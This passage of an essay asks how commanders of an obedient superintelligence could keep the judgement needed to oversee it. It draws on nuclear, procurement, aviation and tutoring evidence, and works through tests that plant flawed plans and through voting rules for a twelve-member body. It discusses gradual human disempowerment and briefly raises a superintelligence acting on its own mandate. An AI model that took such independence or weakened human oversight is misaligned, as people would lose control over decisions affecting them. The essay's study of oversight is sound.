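In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera apply to soldiers Aristotle's view that a good person sees what a situation calls for without working it out from rules. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to attack, and still miss a reason not to attack them. Wood and Rebera think no AI system could have this sensitivity. That seems doubtful for a superintelligence, which could presumably describe any reason a thoughtful officer would notice,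 though the commander would still have to feel how much that reason matters.

In the delta, moral judgement might mean noticing that moving the villages would separate old people from their families' graves. A commander who had once had to tell people to leave their homes would probably think of this, but one who had only approved resettlement plans might read the machine's sentence about graves and move on to the costs.

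This objection has good replies. Commanders would still have families, friends and colleagues, so they would practise moral judgement every day even if they never designed a dike. The machine might also free them to think harder about right and wrong. The empathy trial described earlier suggests that machines can give people practice in such skills as well as take it away. Hardly anyone has tested whether delegating decisions weakens moral judgement, and the losses among pilots and doctors are only indirect evidence that it would.

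However, private life may not be quite the right practice for command, because a commander can be kind to everyone she meets and still fail to imagine what an order will do to forty thousand strangers.

Moral deskilling could take two forms. Both would leave the villagers worse off, but only the first would lower the commander's hit rate. If she still cares about the villagers but no longer notices when a plan would hurt them, she will approve plans that she would reject if she understood them. If she stops caring about them, she will want those same plans. Her judgement is then as good as ever by the standard of her own informed wishes, and an obedient machine will serve her new wishes perfectly.

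### Whether handing over decisions would be a loss

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should let superintelligent systems make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. These employees think that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

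Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

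Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

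The flood order involves both governing and completing a task. Designing a dike is a task, like designing a drug, but choosing between dikes and resettlement is part of governing because it decides who loses their land. A competent commander could make that choice and leave the engineering to the machine. A commander who can't tell which parts of a plan are engineering may hand over the choice as well without meaning to.

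The comparison with self-driving cars also works less well for the delta. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and anyone can count crashes. People who disagree about how many farms a fishing village is worth will also disagree about whether the machine's plan was better than a person's.

Much of this dispute was about who should have the final say, which the commanders of an obedient superintelligence never lose. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. That is closer to the commanders' situation, because people could still be giving all the orders in such a world.

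Self-determination is an awkward argument for keeping the commanders in charge, because a small group that rules everyone else already denies it to most people. The commanders' subjects might be better off if a machine took over. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with its own lasting mandate could avoid favouring any person or group and protect people from an operator who used it corruptly or unwisely. Whether that would be an improvement depends on who wrote the mandate and how well they understood what they were asking for.

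Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues are much more worried about the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI turns against them. Governments and economies serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought. As AI replaces people, institutions depend on them less, and votes and purchases also have less influence. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. Leaders who keep people involved anyway will eventually lose out to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of control could be permanent and could even end in human extinction. They argue that making each AI faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough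 to prevent it.

This argument depends heavily on competition, so it applies less to a single group of commanders with no rivals, who could wait while somebody read the plans. Groups with rival machines would be under more pressure not to wait. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15* that an AI that checked in with a person once a day might lose very little, while one that waited for someone to understand every decision about its resources could become very slow. Even without rivals, a commander's impatience could have much the same effect as competition.

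A commander who hands decisions over to an obedient machine can take them back with one order. The risk of handing them over is therefore fairly small for the first commander, who made such decisions herself when she ran a river authority. Her great-grandson could give the same order, but he would never have made such a decision. His first attempts would probably be worse than the machine's, so whenever he considered taking a decision back, he would have a good reason to leave it with the machine.

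## Ways to keep commanders able to judge

A commander who relies on a superintelligence has little reason to start making decisions himself again, so somebody has to deliberately maintain his ability to judge. Nuclear operators, government buyers and airlines already try to do this for people who depend on contractors or autopilots, and commanders could copy many of their methods.

### Keeping people who understand the work

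A company that runs a nuclear power station buys much of its engineering from contractors but remains responsible for safety under its licence. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects it to be an "intelligent customer", meaning one that knows enough to oversee the work it buys. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) lists the abilities this requires. Each ability has a counterpart in the flood example.

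| What a nuclear licensee must be able to do | What a commander would have to do in the delta |
|---|---|
| Understand where and when work is needed | Notice that the delta needs protection, or that old dikes need a second look |
| Specify the work | Decide whether "cost" includes farmland and villages |
| Understand and set suitable standards | Choose how many years the forecast must cover |
| Supervise and control the work | Follow the building of the dikes and know when to stop it |
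| Review, evaluate and accept the result | Measure the height of the land before calling the dikes a success |

When contractors prepare a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, ONR says the licensee needs to check that they used a suitable method and the right data and assumptions, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it. The licensee should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, but it doesn't need the knowledge to carry out the detailed analysis itself. A commander held to this standard would have to defend the plan for the dikes to someone who might ask why the forecast stopped at thirty years, so she couldn't simply pass on the machine's explanation.

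Several people can share this knowledge, but ONR calls the company's board the "ultimate IC", or intelligent customer, and expects its members to have suitable training. It also tells inspectors to check whether any role depends on a single person and whether there is a formal handover when someone new takes over. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) similarly says that the operator should keep knowledge of the design in an easily usable form until it has decommissioned the plant, by which time the designers may be long dead. Commanders would need to keep similar knowledge about dikes that do their worst damage in the fifth decade.

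To support its advice, ONR links poor decisions about contractors to problems at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear construction projects, to the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and to the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. These cases show that a careless customer can contribute to a disaster, but not how much in-house knowledge is enough, because ONR doesn't compare companies that kept more of it with those that kept less.

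The main drawback is that the arrangement requires a staff of experts who spend their time checking other people's work. Under a superintelligence, it would also weaken with each generation. A nuclear company can hire engineers who learned their trade at a contractor, but if the superintelligence is the only contractor, nobody can learn the trade that way. Eventually the commanders' experts will have only read about the work they check.

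### Whether a buyer must have done the work

American officials and scholars disagree about whether reading and oversight are enough. In *Contracting Fairness*, Donald Kettl (2016) told a congressional subcommittee that a government buying from private firms must be a "smart buyer" that specifies clearly what it wants, chooses good suppliers and checks what they deliver. Congress's auditors keep a list of the areas of government most prone to waste and fraud. By Kettl's analysis, poor contract management was a problem in half of the 32 areas then on it. He also judged better contract management essential in half of the 24 cases where an area had come off the list over 25 years.

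Steven Kelman, who ran US procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, agrees in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that buying well is a core skill, but he writes that a government that buys computers or job training "need not know how to produce" them. In his view, it needs to decide what to buy and on what terms, select the supplier, and manage the contract. If he is right, commanders could learn to give good orders without learning hydrology.

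Many engineers think this underestimates what a buyer must know. The *Government Executive* opinion article *Stop Outsourcing Know-How* argues that engineering competence comes from "doing," not "watching." On this view, an agency that contracts out its technical work gradually loses the ability to define the problem, choose an approach and confirm that the solution works. The article goes too far when it adds that no system has ever failed because of an administrative breakdown. Kettl describes a company that the government paid partly by the number of security clearances it approved. The company certified background checks it hadn't finished, and one of the people it cleared later carried out a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. A better contract might have prevented this, but engineering knowledge would not have helped.

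Don DeYoung, writing in Defense Horizons (2009), makes a stronger case for doing some of the work. He calls the government's own scientists and engineers its "yardstick" for measuring what contractors offer. He quotes Wernher von Braun, who said in 1962, as head of a NASA space flight centre, that his staff had to "do a certain amount of this research and development work ourselves" because otherwise they could not properly evaluate contractors' proposals or performance. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found that years of job cuts and outsourcing had removed much of NASA's hands-on knowledge. But DeYoung chose which failures to describe and doesn't count the contracted projects that went well.

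One of his cases shows that keeping experts isn't enough. The contractors building the submarine USS *Seawolf* chose a titanium alloy for its torpedo-tube doors, and the Navy's programme office approved. The alloy was as strong as steel and half the weight, but seawater could make it crack under stress. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory had measured this kind of cracking in titanium alloys many years earlier, but nobody asked them. The Navy discovered the mistake by luck, when a hinge pin made of the same alloy broke in a press during construction.

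Much of the disagreement arises because people have different purchases in mind. Someone who buys office computers can compare prices and return one that doesn't work, but a navy can't return a submarine door that fails at depth. An obedient superintelligence removes many of the problems that Kettl and Kelman want buyers to manage, because it won't inflate its prices or certify work it hasn't done. Somebody still has to say what the order is for and notice what a plan leaves out, and the engineers' argument is most convincing on those points. The trial of junior programmers described earlier also supports their argument, since those who had worked without AI were better at finding errors.

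Commanders could also write some of their judgement into rules. For example, every river plan might have to explain what happens to the silt. Such a checklist takes almost no effort, and this rule would have exposed the flaw in the dike plan. Kelman accepts that rules can carry what an organisation has learned, so that nobody has to rediscover it. But he also describes how Soviet technicians in Cuba in 1962 laid out missile batteries in the pattern they used at home, which made the batteries easy for American spy planes to find. The thirty-year limit on forecasts was also a rule, and people who don't know why a rule exists can't tell when to break it.

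### Practice without the machine

Airlines face a milder version of the commanders' problem. In its guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying by hand and asks airlines to identify suitable chances to do so on ordinary flights. In a separate safety alert, the FAA (2022) asks airlines to include manual flying in company policy, ground training and proficiency checks. The European regulator, EASA, also recommends a balance between automation and manual skill.

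Airlines can decline this advice, because the FAA's guidance has no legal force and EASA's recommendations are not mandatory, although both regulators have binding rules on other parts of pilot training. Still, the industry seems convinced by the advice. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from the regional aviation safety group RASG-PA, reports a survey with 5,650 respondents. Overall, respondents said that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice and need to maintain them whatever generation of aircraft they fly. The survey is evidence of what people in aviation believe, but it did not test how much practice is enough.

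People can also practise the wrong skills. Casner and colleagues tested Boeing 747 pilots who had mostly kept up their hand flying but not their navigation, and the pilots did badly at navigation. A commander who wrote her own speeches and chaired every meeting might feel she was keeping her skills while losing the ability to notice what is missing from a flood plan.

A commander could practise judging plans directly. Each month, someone would pick one of the machine's plans at random and give her only the problem it was meant to solve. She would write down what she wanted, what might go wrong and which facts she needed before reading the plan and the machine's explanation. Nobody would have to build anything she designed, so the exercise would mainly take up her time, about a tenth of it at two working days a month.

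In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that a system for dividing tasks between people and AI should occasionally give a person a task that an AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain the person's skill. The system could also require experts to explain their judgements in detail or list the ways a plan might fail. For junior staff, it would track each person's progress and choose tasks slightly beyond their present ability, then withdraw the AI's help as they improved. The researchers prefer giving people real tasks to having them watch an AI work. They haven't tested the design.

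Real work has an advantage over exercises because people find out what their decisions did. A future commander might govern one small valley for ten years, much as Ottoman princes governed provinces, while the machine intervened only to prevent deaths. The people in the valley would have worse roads and poorer harvests than their neighbours so that the commander could learn from mistakes, and they might reasonably object.

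All these schemes depend on the commander making an effort. To keep people from approving by habit, Tomašev and colleagues recommend demanding more thought only where a decision is critical or uncertain. That might give commanders too little practice on ordinary plans, which is a reason to demand more thought on a few of those too, chosen at random. A commander who must explain her judgement in writing can order the machine to write the explanation, as some of the junior programmers used AI when they were supposed to work without it.

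### The machine as a teacher

An obedient superintelligence might teach better than any human because it would know every subject, never lose patience and be available at any hour. Today's systems provide some evidence of how well people would learn from it.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed research on generative AI in education. They found strong evidence about cause and effect in 52 of 1,686 papers. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when it produced their work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The studies had conflicting results on whether an AI tutor should give hints before answers. Some gains lasted between three days and a week, and the review found no evidence on whether they last much longer.

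Three recent trials of AI tutoring had encouraging results. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Everyone took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. People with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. On average, their gains were within 0.6 points of those from human tutors. The researchers work for a company, Handshake AI. They tested people straight after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much anyone remembered a month later.

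*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial among pupils preparing for GCSE science, exams that English pupils usually take at 16. Those with access to an AI tutor scored 13.95 marks on average, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 30.7% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the tutor, which could have distorted the comparison. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the third trial, which involved 165 pupils in five UK schools. Human tutors supervised an AI, and they checked and could revise every message it drafted. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone.

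Money is unlikely to be an obstacle. The cheapest tutor in StudentBench cost about seven cents per session and produced gains equivalent to human tutoring. A bigger concern is whether the learner does the work. A review by Walker and colleagues describes a study by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which an AI tutor on a mathematics website significantly improved pupils' results on the material they practised only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A school can insist on this, but a commander can tell the machine to skip to the next lesson. Her own impression of the lessons would also be a poor guide to how much she had learned, because the review found that students often enjoyed learning with AI more but learned no more.

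The machine could help most with the slow feedback that makes flood plans hard to learn from. It could simulate a delta, let a commander choose where to build dikes, and show her that same afternoon how the land would have sunk after fifty years. She could then try again with a different river. After a hundred rivers she would probably ask about silt without prompting, although no trial has tested anything this ambitious. But she would not feel a simulated famine as she would a real one, and she might learn to predict the harm without learning how much it mattered to her.

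Learning from the machine could also make her trust it too readily. In a small study of 42 undergraduates by Islam and colleagues, included in the Stanford review, those who had to answer each question themselves before consulting an AI rated it as less credible than those who could use it freely. It is unknown whether answering first made their trust more accurate. In other work the review covers, making students try first did not significantly improve learning. A commander who wrote down her own answer first would still have a record of what she could do without help.

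### Planting flawed plans

Airport security scanners can add a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the person at the screen notices. An examiner could test a commander the same way by slipping flawed plans among the real ones. The machine would be under orders never to carry out a planted plan, and would tell her afterwards which ones were tests. Since the examiner knows which plans are flawed, they can measure how many she catches without waiting decades to see how real plans turn out.

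Suppose a competent commander rejects 80% of bad plans, and the examiner wants to know if her hit rate has fallen to 50%. If it is still 80%, she should have at most a 5% chance of failing the test. If it has fallen to 50%, she should have at least an 80% chance of failing. The usual formula for the number of planted plans is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.8 − 0.5)]² ≈ 12.9.

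The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and 80% in the requirements. About 13 planted plans are enough. On average, she would catch ten or eleven of them at the higher hit rate and six or seven at the lower one.

The formula is an approximation, because nobody can catch half a plan. The exact chances depend on where the examiner sets the pass mark.

| Planted plans | She fails if she catches | Chance of failing at a hit rate of 80% | Chance of failing at a hit rate of 50% |
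|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7 or fewer | 3% | 71% |
| 13 | 8 or fewer | 10% | 87% |
| 17 | 10 or fewer | 4% | 83% |

Thirteen plans come close to meeting both requirements, and 17 meet them exactly. Either number is small compared with the thousand real plans she might read in a year. Detecting a small decline takes many more planted plans, about 109 to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 70%, so a short test would probably miss the start of a decline.

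A commander could pass by rejecting everything, so the examiner must include sound plans among the flawed ones. Of 20 sound plans, a commander with a 5% false-alarm rate will reject one on average, and one who tosses a coin will reject ten. A single failure shouldn't end a career, because a competent commander with a 3% chance of failing each year has about a 60% chance of failing at least once in thirty years. A second test after each failure would prevent most wrongful dismissals.

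She might also catch a flawed plan for a bad reason, such as a distrust of long reports. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI much like the commanders' machine, which carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals. Yao argues that when such a system can produce an essay or a plan, submitting one no longer shows that a person understands it. Examiners should therefore ask people to defend their decisions aloud and apply their reasoning to new cases. The argument is philosophical and isn't backed by a trial, but it applies well to the planted plans. Ten minutes of questions would show whether she rejected the dike plan because of the silt.

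Testing commanders by planting flawed plans can go wrong in several ways. Commanders may learn the sort of flaw that examiners like to plant and stop looking for others. They may approve a doubtful plan because they assume it is only a test. And an obedient machine will tell a commander which plans are planted if she asks, unless it has orders to keep this secret. A commander who could cancel those orders alone could cheat, so cancelling them would have to require the agreement of several members of the commanding body.

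### A commanding body of twelve

Suppose twelve commanders decide together, each judging plans independently. A competent commander rejects 80% of bad plans, one who has lost all judgement rejects 5%, and both reject 5% of good plans. How often the group stops good or bad plans depends on how many commanders are competent and how many must reject a plan to stop it.

| Competent members | Votes needed to reject a plan | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected |
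|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | Any seven | 98% | Almost none |
| Eight | Any seven | 56% | Almost none |
| Six | Any seven | 8% | Almost none |
| One | Any one | 89% | 46% |
| Three | Two of the three competent members | 90% | Under 1% |

A twelve-member body that decides by majority can have six excellent judges and still approve nearly every bad plan, because the other six vote for those plans. Giving every member a veto stops most bad plans, but also nearly half the good ones. Three competent members do almost as well as twelve would, if the others leave the decision to them.

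The commanders don't all have to understand every subject. If each member of a body of twelve learned two subjects thoroughly, the body could have three good judges in each of eight subjects. Members' scores on plans planted to test them would help the body decide whom to trust on rivers, for example, since members can compare scores without knowing any hydrology.

The figures assume that the three experts make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same machine and make the same mistakes, they will stop 80% of bad plans instead of 90%. Dividing up the subjects could also mean that nobody understands a whole plan, as happened with Forster's Machine. Some members should therefore learn neighbouring subjects, and each group should explain its reasons to the rest before it decides.

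Three people are also too few to keep a skill alive on their own, so the body would still need a larger community of hydrologists outside it. These outsiders could also notice mistakes that all twelve had missed. They would need the right to speak before a decision, which the scientists who knew about titanium alloys did not have. They would be a stronger safeguard if they could refuse an order, as some parliaments could refuse a king.

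Yao goes further and argues that a few experts are not enough if everyone else has lost the ability to question decisions. People affected by a decision need reasons they can understand and a way to change the result. But a public that can judge orders can also criticise the people who give them. Rulers who want to keep power may see this as a threat, so educating the public could be the protection they are least willing to provide.

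Somebody also has to order this training. A nuclear company trains its staff partly because the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can inspect it, but nobody has that authority over the commanders. The first generation of commanders would therefore have to set up the programme themselves, while they still remembered what their own experience had taught them.

They could also make the programme harder for their successors to abolish by ordering the machine to accept a cancellation only after all twelve members had taken the test and seen one another's scores. A body that had just failed badly would then at least know what it was giving up. It could still cancel the programme, and an obedient machine would comply. A permanent order would be dangerous, as the captain in *WALL-E* discovered, because the programme may one day need to change.

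### When the examiners have declined too

Even if the programme survives, the examiners grow up with the same machine as the commanders, and after two or three generations they may no longer be able to recognise a bad plan. Suppose that only 60% of the plans they label as flawed really are flawed. A commander who rejects 80% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones would reject 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50% of the plans labelled as flawed. The test would make an excellent commander look as if she had lost much of her judgement, and it would give top marks to someone who shared all the examiners' misconceptions.

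The first generation could guard against this by writing the tests in advance. If all twelve commanders take the same 13 planted plans each year and no plan is reused, ninety years of tests require 1,170 plans. A few dozen experts could write those in a year or two and lock away the answers and the reasons for them. Each generation could also compare its scores with those of the first.

But an archive goes out of date, because after ninety years rivers may have changed course and people may have stopped growing the crops in the questions. The machine could update the details while keeping each flaw, but people would have to trust it to do so correctly. The archive would also cover only the dangers that the first generation knew about. An examiner could add historical decisions with the names removed, such as building a dam that silted up or introducing a fish that ate the other fish in its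 lake. The results of those decisions are known, so marking the answers takes no expert knowledge.

The machine could probably set and mark most of the test. It knows more hydrology than any examiner, and would mark honestly if the commanders told it to. Its verdict on a technical fault, such as a dike too low to hold back the flood, would be hard to improve on. But to judge whether a commander would want a plan's results, it would have to rely on its own idea of her wishes, which it may have formed partly by watching her approve plans carelessly.

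The machine could instead ask the commander to judge each plan twice, first in the ordinary way. It would then spend a day showing her the consequences, including a walk around the simulated delta, and giving her the best arguments against the plan, before asking her again. If she changed her mind, her first answer would count as a mistake by her own standard, without an examiner having to judge it. Over many plans, the two sets of answers would give estimates of her hit rate and false-alarm rate.

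This is probably the most useful test for a late generation, because it needs no human expert. But it does need a commander who can follow a day's explanation and is then willing to admit a mistake. If she takes in nothing and repeats her answer, she will appear never to make mistakes.
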